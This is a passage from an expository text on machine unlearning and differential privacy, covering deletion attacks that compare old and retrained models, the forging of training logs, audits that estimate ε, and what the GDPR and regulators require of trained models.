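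### Privacy for the random choices in training

In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), Gupta, Jung and colleagues used differential privacy to address a different problem with adaptive requests. They wanted the new model to match a retrained one even when people base their deletion requests on what the developer publishes, and they showed that SISA training can fail to do this.

In one example, every training record appears twice, and the developer divides the records at random among three shards. Each shard's model has memorized its own records. The majority vote is right about a record only if its two copies landed in different shards, which happens two thirds of the time. Suppose that everyone whose records the system gets right asks for deletion, and no one else does. Both copies of every remaining record are then in a single shard, so only one of the three models has memorized it,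 and the system gets every remaining record wrong. A system retrained from scratch would divide the remaining records at random again and get about two thirds of them right.

SISA normally matches retraining because the deletion requests don't depend on how the developer divided the data. Here the published predictions revealed the division, and the requests depended on it. Gupta and colleagues therefore make the published outputs differentially private with respect to the random choices in training, for example by adding noise when they combine the shards' votes. They prove that a guarantee for requests fixed in advance then extends to adaptive ones, with a somewhat larger tolerance. In tests on three image datasets, less noise than the theorem requires defeated their own attack with little loss of accuracy.

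This protection does not help in the example of the three numbers. Adding numbers involves no random choices, so the published sum cannot reveal any, and the condition of Gupta and colleagues holds automatically. The new sum matches retraining exactly but still reveals the deleted record, because the data themselves need protection. Retraining with fresh randomness solves the problem Gupta and colleagues studied, but not the one Chourasia and Shah found.

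### Comparing the old model with the new one

An observer who has both the original model and the retrained one can compare them to learn about the deleted record, without any theory about how people react. If the hospital publishes an exact total severity score of 41, deletes our patient's record and then publishes 40, anyone can subtract and learn that her score was 1, though neither total reveals this alone. *Deletion inference, reconstruction, and compliance in machine (un)learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) reports such attacks on several kinds of model after perfect retraining. By querying a nearest-neighbour classifier before and after a deletion, an attacker could recover almost all the features of the deleted record. From simple language models that count pairs or triples of words, an attacker could extract a deleted sentence in full.

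Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extended the comparison to larger language models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on a set of texts. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without a randomly chosen 10%. The attacker knows the beginning of each deleted text, usually the first half, and can see the probabilities that both models assign to each possible next token. For each token, the attacker calculates

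log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

and continues the text with the token that has the highest q. The weight w, which was 2 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama, exaggerates the difference between the models. The attacker also ignores tokens that the old model considered extremely unlikely, to avoid producing nonsense.

Suppose a patient's notes continue with the word "lupus". The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 30% and "lupus" 20%, so by itself it would guess wrong. The new model gives them 35% and 2%. With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old²/p_new, which is 0.26 for "asthma" and 2 for "lupus". The sharp fall in the probability of "lupus" shows that the deleted text contained it.

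The table gives the share of deleted texts that each attack completed exactly.

| Deleted texts | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
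| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On synthetic medical notes, with an attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth, the figures were 0%, 14% and 21%. Retraining therefore protected the deleted texts from anyone who saw only the new model. Much of the leak came from the old model, which the developer cannot take back once people have downloaded it. Publishing the new model also made the old one more revealing, and for Phi-1.5 this more than doubled the attacker's success rate on two of the three datasets. The increase was smaller when the old model had trained for longer and so had already memorized more of the texts.

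Wu and colleagues tried two defences on Phi-1.5 and the news articles. Adding unrelated text to the retraining data, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, reduced the leak only slightly. Adding noise to the retraining updates worked better. With enough noise, comparing the two models revealed little more than the old model did alone, but the new model was barely better on the remaining texts than one with no fine-tuning. Noise added during retraining also can't protect the old model, which has already been trained.

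### What several private releases reveal together

If the old model was private from the start, the comparison cannot reveal much. Suppose the hospital trains with ε-differential privacy (δ = 0), retrains with fresh randomness when our patient leaves, and publishes both models. An observer wants to know whether she was ever in the data. The two training runs are independent, so the probability ratio for the pair of models is the product of the separate ratios:

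(Pr[old model | with her] / Pr[old model | without her]) × (Pr[new model | without her] / Pr[new model | without her]) ≤ e^ε × 1

The second ratio is 1 because the new model was trained without her record in either case. The new model can still help an attacker who knows nothing about the other patients, since it roughly shows what their data look like. But the limit of e^ε, which did not apply to the exact totals of 41 and 40, already holds for an attacker who knows every other record exactly, so the new model can only bring a less informed attacker closer to that limit.

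Each private model that the hospital trains while her record is in the data multiplies the ratio by up to e^ε, so the privacy losses add up, as they do over the steps of DP-SGD. This rule is called composition. Twelve monthly models with ε = 0.5 each permit a total ε of 6. If she leaves and the hospital retrains every later model without her record, the total stops growing, provided her deletion request did not depend on the earlier models and the hospital kept no hidden state. Deletion therefore helps even a patient whom private training already protects. For Rényi divergences, the rule holds even when each algorithm depends on earlier outputs, which gives the term p · ε_dp.

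A guarantee that applies to each release separately can fail to protect against comparisons between releases. Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper on undeleted records demonstrates this with random strings of bits, and two-digit numbers work the same way. Suppose the hospital first publishes a random number from 0 to 99, say 83. When a patient aged 41 asks for deletion, it adds her age to 83 and publishes the last two digits of the sum, 24. Each number alone is random, but together they reveal her age. Chourasia and Shah's definition covers only what people see after the deletion. They deliberately exclude comparisons with earlier releases, arguing that the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request.

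*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* combines privacy for the whole series of releases with exact deletion. Adding or removing one operation may change the probability of the entire series only within the bounds set by ε and δ. Two histories that leave the same data must also give the same distribution of answers from then on. Joining and leaving count as two operations, so a patient who does both has a total guarantee of 2ε when δ = 0.

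For running totals, a method that reuses blocks of noise meets both requirements. With 1,024 releases and ε = 0.5, each total contains at most 11 draws of Laplace noise with a scale of 44, so the typical error is about 200. Dividing ε equally among the releases would give an error of about 2,900. The paper also proves that exact deletion sometimes requires a further loss of accuracy, such as when counting the distinct values in a dataset.

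### How a deletion can expose the people who stay

Comparing releases can also expose someone who never asked for deletion. Cohen and colleagues consider a dataset with ten zeros, twelve ones and one value in between, either 1/4 or 3/4. The median of these 23 numbers is 1. If someone with a 1 leaves, the lower median of the remaining 22 is the value in between, which belongs to somebody else.

An exact median is not private even when released once, so they also construct a task that a private algorithm can perform well once. The number of dummy records in the dataset determines which questions about the other records the algorithm must answer. An attacker owns the dummy records and deletes them one at a time. After each deletion, a correctly retrained algorithm has to answer new questions about the other records, and eventually the attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The number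 of dummy records must grow with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The task is artificial, but it shows that a series of releases may not be private even if each release is private by itself.

Ordinary deletions can also expose people whose data stays in the training set. Cianfarani and Cohen describe Bob, who tests a trial version of a model, finds nothing about himself and does not ask for deletion. The company then processes everyone else's requests together and publishes the final weights. The new model repeats Bob's personal information, and it is too late for him to object. Cianfarani and Cohen also cite experiments by Carlini and colleagues, in which removing the records most vulnerable to membership inference made other records more vulnerable.

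Cohen and colleagues respond with a definition that protects only the people whose records remain. Updates may reveal the deleted records, but they must not reveal more about the remaining records than the first release and the deleted records already did. For example, a hospital could publish a differentially private total of its patients' scores once, then subtract each departing patient's exact score. This exposes the scores of those who leave but protects everyone else without new noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person has the right to take that risk knowingly with her own data, but not with other people's.

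### Models made from a private model

Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation. If the larger model is private, the smaller one has the same guarantee, as long as the developer does not use the patients' records again to make it. Gupta and colleagues state the general rule, known as post-processing, that any computation on a private output is also private if it does not use the data again.

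This follows from the original definition. Let f be the procedure that turns the hospital's model into a smaller one. The smaller model has a given property exactly when the larger model is in the set of models that f turns into smaller models with that property. The definition already limits the probability of every such set. If f makes random choices of its own, the same limit holds for each choice and so also on average.

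Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' scans with ε = 0.5, then distils twenty versions of it for different clinics without using the scans again. The total ε for all twenty-one models is still 0.5, because the distilled versions contain no information about the patients beyond what the first model revealed. If the hospital used the scans again for distillation, each version would add to the total.

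Deleting a record from the original model does not change models that the hospital has already made from it. If the hospital trained without differential privacy and retrains the large model after our patient leaves, the twenty small versions still imitate the old one. To erase her influence, the hospital must distil each of them again from the new model. Post-processing extends an unlearning guarantee to any version made after the deletion, because applying f to two similar distributions cannot make them less similar. The guarantee does not cover versions made earlier, or copies that other people have downloaded and modified.

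### Deletion as confidentiality or control

Some researchers define deletion without comparing the model to a retrained one. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan proposed in 2020 that after a deletion, both the developer's internal state and everything other people have seen should look as though the person had never taken part. A developer cannot know in advance who will ask for deletion, so it would have to keep everyone's data confidential from the start. Cohen and colleagues, in the paper proposing deletion-as-control, call this requirement "deletion-as-confidentiality" and object that it rules out a public message board, where posts are meant to be read by others.

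A private model can meet this standard within ε and δ without changing. Gao and colleagues use the same standard to prove that strong differential privacy prevents all their before-and-after attacks. They also propose a weaker version, in which other people may learn that a record was deleted but not which one.

Deletion-as-control drops the secrecy requirement. It compares what really happened with an imaginary version in which Alice never contacts the developer but everyone else sends the same messages. The developer's state after her deletion must have a plausible explanation in the imaginary version. If Bob copied Alice's post and published it under his own name, his copy may stay, because his messages are the same in both versions.

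The hospital's noisy total of 43.3 was the true total of 41 plus noise of 2.3. A true total of 40, without our patient, plus noise of 3.3 is also a plausible explanation, because it gives the same figure and is only 1.65 times less likely. The hospital therefore needs to do nothing more about her request if it has deleted her record and has not stored the 2.3.

If the hospital keeps updating its model, training each version privately on its own is not enough. Cohen and colleagues require privacy for the whole series of models and for the information the developer stores between updates. With that protection, the developer need not adjust its models when someone leaves, and accuracy does not depend on how many people have left.

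The definitions give different verdicts on the three-number example and on a single private model that the developer never updates.

| Standard | What must not depend on the deleted record | Exact sum, when others react to it | Unchanged private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to retraining | The new model, compared with retraining on the remaining data | Passes | Passes for one record, within ε and δ |
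| Chourasia and Shah | The new model, including through other people's requests | Fails | Passes for each record, within ε_dp |
| Deletion-as-confidentiality | The developer's state and everything others have seen | Fails | Passes for each record if the developer deletes the data |
| Deletion-as-control | The developer's state, given what others did | Passes | Passes for each record if the developer deletes the data |

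Under deletion-as-control, even if all 10,000 patients withdrew, the hospital could keep using a private model that works as well as before. If the model instead had to resemble one retrained without their data, it could be no better than a model trained on nothing. Cohen and colleagues accept that the hospital can keep its model because each patient still has her own guarantee. They make an exception for data collected without proper consent, where they think the developer may have to give up everything it gained.

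### Whether other people's choices count

Deletion-as-control also addresses the three-number example. The person with −2 chose to leave and would make the same choice in the imaginary version without the middle record, so the developer would again end up with only the 2. On this view, the developer has fully erased the record, and what remains is its effect on somebody else before the deletion. The median attack is similar because other participants put copies of the deleted number back into the data, much as Bob reposted Alice's message.

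One practical reason to draw the line here is that a developer can delete records and retrain models but cannot undo other people's decisions. Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that Chourasia and Shah's standard, like deletion-as-confidentiality, rules out exact sums and message boards, which many people would not want to give up for erasure.

The patient could reply that the developer helped cause the leak by publishing a revealing model, and that she is equally exposed however the information leaked. The developer also could not avoid the problem by ignoring adaptive requests, since people like Alice have good reason to ask for deletion once they see what a model reveals.

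If the hospital published only differentially private models, the two sides have much less to disagree about. Its patients' relatives may still react to the models, but their decisions can reveal no more about her than the models do. For a single published model with ε = 0.5, any pattern of withdrawals by others is at most 1.65 times as likely with her record in the training data as without it, provided they react only to the model.

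## What a claim of unlearning can rest on

Every definition of deletion discussed so far assumes that the hospital did what it claims. Our patient cannot see the training run, the forget set or the noise. An expert acting for her could inspect the model, attack it, or ask the hospital to prove how it produced the model. Inspecting the model can establish the least of the three, though it seems the most direct.

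### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's weights do not show which data went into it, because different data can produce the same weights. Stochastic gradient descent moves the weights by the average gradient of a batch, and many batches have nearly the same average. For example, suppose a model has one weight and trains on batches of three scans. If our patient's scan has a gradient of 5 and the other two have gradients of 1 and 0, the average is 2. Three other scans with gradients of 3, 2 and 1 also average 2, so they would move the weight by the same amount.

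The hospital could offer a training log as well as the final weights. The log lists the weights after every step and the batch that produced them. A verifier repeats each step and checks that the result lands within a small tolerance of the recorded weights. Researchers designed such logs to show that a developer had trained a model and not stolen it, and a thief would have only the finished model to work from. A hospital that wants to fake a deletion already has the whole log. It can keep every recorded set of weights and replace only the batches that contained the patient's scan. The edited log describes a training run without her that ends in the unchanged model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and their attack handles each affected batch as follows:

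1. Draw a pool of examples from the data that remain.
2. Draw many candidate batches from the pool.
3. Keep the candidate whose update lands closest to the recorded weights.

With a small network trained on MNIST and batches of 1,000 images, the substitutes were within about 10⁻⁶ of the recorded weights. They were within 10⁻⁴ even when the attack could use only 1,000 images in total.

Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. If single gradients have a total variance of σ², the average of b independent ones lies at least t from the mean with probability at most

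σ²/(bt²)

With σ = 1, b = 1,000 and t = 0.1, this is 10%. Two random batches will therefore produce averages within 0.2 of each other at least 81% of the time, even if they have no examples in common. Thudi and colleagues prove that a developer with unlimited fresh data and a free choice of batch size can extend almost any dataset so that a log made entirely from other examples passes at any tolerance above zero.

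Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that definitions based on closeness to a retrained model are wrong. The second conclusion goes too far for (ε, δ)-unlearning. Forging, which means choosing batches of other data to imitate a training example, refutes any definition that requires only that some training run without the patient could have ended in these weights. The (ε, δ) definition fixes the training algorithm and compares how often it produces each kind of model. A hospital that picks its batches to imitate the patient's scan is no longer running that algorithm. Thudi and colleagues reply that someone could choose the batches so that the whole distribution of weights matches, but this also replaces one algorithm with another.

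Their practical point holds for every kind of deletion, though. Nobody can establish from the weights alone that the hospital trained without her.

### How practical forging is

Forging also takes computation. If the patient's scan appears in 10 of 1,000 batches, the attack takes less computation than retraining only when it tries fewer than 100 candidates for each of those 10 batches.

A verifier may also be able to spot the substitution. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors that forging leaves with the errors that honest recomputation leaves. Honest errors arise because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics cards choose the order for speed. For a small network on MNIST with batches of 100, the largest honest errors were of these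 sizes:

| Recomputation | Ordinary settings | Settings that fix the order of operations |
|---|---|---|
| On the same type of card | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| On a different type of card | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

Forging entire batches produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones at the usual numerical precision. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training, the forgery errors were still about 100 times larger.

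One patient's deletion request is much easier to forge because the forger has to replace only one example per batch. The forging error then ranged from about ten times the honest error to nearly 100,000 times, depending on the example and the stage of training. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than the honest error. Forging worked best on examples that the model already classified well, because their gradients were small and could be replaced with other small gradients. It worked worst early in training, when gradients were large. The hospital would therefore have the most trouble hiding the steps at which the patient's scan changed the weights most, and a verifier needs to detect only one of those steps.

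Choosing the tolerance is harder than these results suggest. If a verifier measures errors of 10⁻⁸ on its own card and sets the tolerance there, an honest hospital that trained on another type of card could fail with an error of 10⁻⁶, even with the order of operations fixed. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would admit errors about as large as those Thudi and colleagues achieved by forging. In earlier work discussed by Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring zero error, which existing attacks cannot reach. That works if the verifier has the original hardware, software and random seeds, which Suliman and colleagues consider unrealistic as a general rule.

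Forging with no error may be impossible in practice. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues reduce the task to a system of linear equations. The system can have infinitely many solutions, but most are not valid images with permitted pixel values and labels. They conjecture that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how much of the space of possible examples could stand in for a given one. If the gradients have to match within t, the volume of suitable substitutes is at most proportional to

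t^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of features in an example and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the example barely affects the gradient. In linear regression r is 2. With 20 features and t = 0.01, the volume is about 10⁻¹⁸, leaving out constants. Someone who drew examples at random would almost never find a substitute, so Dixit and colleagues suggest that auditors look for strange data in the claimed batches. However, a forger searches for substitutes and does not depend on a lucky draw, and the bound says little when the tolerance is loose.

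All this work assumes that the verifier has the weights from every training step. Saving them for a model like VaultGemma, with a billion weights and 100,000 steps, would take about 400 terabytes at four bytes per weight. A patient who receives only the finished model cannot recompute the steps to check the claim.

### Turning error rates into an estimated ε

An attack on a deletion method can at least produce a number. Audits of private training compare models trained with and without a canary, whereas an audit of unlearning compares many unlearned models with many retrained ones. An attacker sees one model at a time and guesses which kind it is. Let a be the share of unlearned models that the attacker mistakes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models mistaken for unlearned ones. The estimate is

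ε̂ = max{ ln((1 − δ − a)/b), ln((1 − δ − b)/a) }

The formula has two parts because the unlearning guarantee limits the ratio of probabilities in both directions. Suppose the attacker mistakes 10% of unlearned models for retrained ones and 40% of retrained models for unlearned ones, and δ is negligible. The first part gives ln(0.9/0.4), or about 0.8, and the second gives ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. The estimate is the larger value, 1.8. If the deletion method satisfied ε = 1, no attack could have error rates this low, apart from sampling error.

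Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, used this formula to judge a public competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2023. Entrants had to remove the influence of some users' photographs from a model that guessed people's ages from their faces, in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take. The organisers received 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams.

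The organisers ran each submission 512 times from the same original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each deleted photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct answer and looked for the cut-off that best separated the two groups. They also tried pairs of cut-offs, because some methods produced confidence levels that clustered more tightly than those of retrained models. The strongest of these attacks determined the photograph's ε. A photograph's points halved with each increase of 0.5 in its ε, and the final score also fell if the model lost accuracy.

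For their report, the organisers repeated the tests with 1,024 models of each kind and newly trained original models. Several leading entries scored better than the five published methods the organisers chose for comparison. Most entries first damaged the model, for example by resetting some layers or adding noise to the weights, and then repaired it by training on the retain set. The entry that scored best on forgetting removed 99% of the weights and lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

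The tests also cast doubt on the popular shortcut of comparing only the average accuracy of unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. Several methods had similar accuracy gaps but very different scores. Two groups of models can make the same number of mistakes but differ greatly on individual photographs, which are what matter to a person who asked for deletion.

### What a good audit result does not cover

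The most careful version of the competition's test draws 1,024 new models of each kind and repeats the procedure 20 times. It therefore requires retraining 20,480 models, even though the method being tested is meant to avoid retraining. Versions that needed less compute mostly preserved the ranking, although the one that needed the least, which the competition had used, underrated one method. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a developer could test a method thoroughly once and then rely on the result, but only if the method performs equally well on new data and new requests. Their estimates apply to one dataset and one forget set.

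The evidence on whether results carry over is mixed. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods on five image datasets and two kinds of network, using more than 100,000 unlearned models. They tuned every method with 300 combinations of settings and repeated each evaluation from ten starting points. The competition's best method was less reliable on other datasets and networks. Two other entries did consistently well, including against a strong attack that examines each deleted record separately. Because that attack takes so much computation, Cadet and colleagues used it only on methods that had already passed a weaker one.

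The competition's entrants also designed their methods to score well on its test, so their advantage might shrink on a different test. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite work in which the same model passed one test and failed another. They warn that a provider could report only the tests it passed. A patient who hears that the hospital's model "passed" would need to know which tests the hospital ran and whether it chose them before seeing the results.

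### When deleting one record exposes others

Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, studied what happens when a developer trains privately and then applies a deletion method anyway. They trained 500 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so about 250 models were trained on any given image. They used DP-SGD with ε = 2 and ε = 6 and then applied three approximate deletion methods. For each image, they measured how much more often a membership inference attack classified it as training data for models trained on it than for models trained without it.

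Every deleted image became safer. But the measured risk for some of the retained images ended up above the limit that private training had guaranteed. This happened to more of the retained images when the team deleted the most exposed images than when it deleted the least exposed. Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in the experiments mentioned earlier.

The exact number of exposed images is uncertain. With 250 models of each kind, a false-alarm rate of 1% means two or three models, so one model more or fewer changes the ratio a lot. Among tens of thousands of images, some would exceed the limit by chance. Gu and colleagues also define the risk as a ratio in some places and as its logarithm in others. At ε = 2, the privacy guarantee allows a ratio of about 7.4, so comparing the ratio with 2 would flag many images within the limit. Neither problem easily explains why deleting the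 riskiest images exposed more of the others.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the problem. If a deletion method continues training on the retained records without a privacy guarantee of its own, it is not post-processing, so the original guarantee no longer covers the result. Suppose the hospital trained its model with differential privacy and our patient withdraws. Leaving the model unchanged keeps the original guarantee for everyone, but running an approximate deletion method of this kind to reassure her could weaken it for the other 9,999 patients.

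### Testing slightly altered copies

Most audits test a model on the exact records it was supposed to forget. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) instead tests 100 copies of each deleted image, each with a little random noise added, and counts how often the unlearned and retrained models still recognise them. If the unlearned model recognises the copies more often, the paper says the image has left "residual knowledge". After noisy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, 8.5% of deleted images left residual knowledge at a noise level of 0.013, which is too small for a person to notice. The figure was 11% on a much smaller dataset with another deletion method.

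The study does not measure how much two separately retrained models differ, which we need to know to interpret these percentages. Hsu and colleagues compare the retrained model with itself, which gives a ratio of exactly 1, and they treat exact unlearning as if it would make two models agree on every image. But separately retrained models can disagree too, so each will recognise some altered copies more often than the other. Without knowing how often that happens, we can't tell how much of the 8.5% comes from the deleted data.

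Their results for CIFAR-10 also include error rates, which tell a different story.

| Noise level | Deleted images with "residual knowledge" | Retrained model's errors on altered copies | Unlearned model's errors on altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.006 | 5.3% | 11.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.013 | 8.5% | 14.8% | 50.1% |
| 0.031 | 7.0% | 26.7% | 90.9% |

At a noise level of 0.013, the unlearned model got half of the altered copies wrong, compared with about 15% for the retrained one. The two models were therefore easy to tell apart, but mostly not because the unlearned one still remembered the images, since it recognised only a minority of the copies more often than the retrained model did. The noise in its training may have made it more sensitive to alterations in any image. Error rates on altered copies of other images would help settle this, but the study reports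 them only for the deleted ones.

Hsu and colleagues propose extra training that penalises a model for recognising altered copies, to keep recognition at or below the retrained model's level. At a noise level of 0.031, the resulting model made errors on 61.9% of copies, again far above 26.7%. The training reduces what they call residual knowledge but can leave a recognisable mark, like the unusually low membership scores that identified unlearned models in the guessing game of Brimhall and colleagues.

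They also prove that altered inputs can reveal more than one would expect from the (ε, δ) bound, but only with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this is about one in 20,000. The original guarantee still applies to any question an observer puts to the model, including ones about altered scans.

### Proving how the hospital made the model

A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried. It has to establish both that the deletion algorithm has the claimed property and that the hospital ran that algorithm. Papers on certified unlearning prove the first. Thudi and colleagues stress that the second is separate, and that even a certified method needs outside scrutiny to establish it.

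An auditor could watch the training run or repeat it, but either would give the auditor access to patients' scans. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic alternative that lets the hospital convince a verifier that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies them to unlearning and also tries to prevent forging. It treats any batch of retained examples as a forgery if its update imitates that of a batch containing deleted examples, even if the batches differ in size.

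Such a proof has to cover how the program chose its batches as well as the arithmetic of each step. Forging works because the developer can look for a convenient batch after seeing the update it has to imitate. The hospital cannot do this if it must commit to its data and its source of random numbers before training starts. Private training needs the same precaution for its noise, so that the hospital cannot redraw the noise until it likes the result.

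Even a correct proof establishes only what it states. The hospital might prove that it trained without record 4,172 while a duplicate of the scan remained in the training data under another number. It might also keep using the old model elsewhere. If the certificate's ε is large, the hospital can follow the procedure exactly and still publish nearly the original model.

### What the law requires

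Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases. These include when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data, when the organisation no longer needs the data, and when it processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include public health and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, and a hospital might be able to invoke either.

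The article doesn't mention trained models. Hsu and colleagues interpret the GDPR as requiring a provider to remove a person's data from the model as well as from its databases. Whether it does depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and asked regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

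If the hospital's model is anonymous in this sense, the GDPR no longer applies to the model, although the patient can still ask the hospital to erase her stored scans. The Board's test concerns what people can extract from the model, so it does not require the model to match a retrained one. The Board lists differential privacy among the relevant safeguards, and resistance to membership inference and data extraction among the relevant evidence. A small ε per patient should therefore help the hospital's case. With an ε of 8, the hospital would have to rely much more on tests showing that the model resists these attacks. The Board also said that regulators may order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model.

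In its February 2025 recommendations on AI, France's regulator, the CNIL, accepts that cost, impossibility or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a model. Where the developer must honour the request, the CNIL will consider which solutions are reasonably available and may allow more time. It discusses retraining the model, or filtering its outputs where retraining would be disproportionate. A filter can stop a model from repeating a patient's details, but it leaves her influence on the weights unchanged, so it would not count as unlearning under any technical definition based on the weights.

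The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226) in 2025. The guidelines treat ε as only one part of a privacy claim. The meaning of ε depends on the unit of protection, such as one scan or one patient, and the protection also depends on correct software, who can access the raw data and how well the organisation secures that data. The guidelines help people judge privacy claims but do not set a standard for erasure.

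None of these documents accepts a particular ε as erasure, so the hospital cannot satisfy them by quoting a number. Nor do they give the patient a value above which the law requires retraining. The figures still matter because without them nobody can tell what a technical claim guarantees. The table lists what to ask for.

| Claim | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Figures to state |
|---|---|---|---|
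| "Trained with differential privacy, so no deletion is needed" | Training with or without one protected unit gives similar distributions of models, within ε and δ | Whether the hospital trained as described; whether a small influence counts as erased; stored copies of the data; the combined influence of many records | ε and δ; whether the unit is a scan or a patient; the ε and δ for the number of deletions expected; the total for all models released |
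| "Certified unlearned" | If the theorem's assumptions hold, the corrected model is close in distribution to a retrained one, within ε and δ | Whether the hospital ran the certified procedure; how much a large ε lets it keep; comparison with the old model; privacy of the retained records | ε and δ; what counts as one record; deletions so far and the maximum before retraining; whether the bound covers each release or the whole series |
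| "Passed membership tests" | The attacks tried did not succeed beyond the reported rates | Stronger attacks; records and requests nobody tested; effects on retained records | Measured ε with its margin of error, and the δ used; whether the tests targeted scans or patients; number of deletions and models tested; which releases the attacker could see |
| "Retrained without the data" | The deleted records did not contribute to the new training run, if the hospital removed every copy and reused nothing made from the old model | Whether the hospital retrained as described; old models still in circulation; what other people's deletion requests reveal; privacy of the retained records | ε = 0 and δ = 0 for the deleted records only; whether the hospital removed single scans or everything from a patient; number of records and copies removed; which releases the new model replaces |
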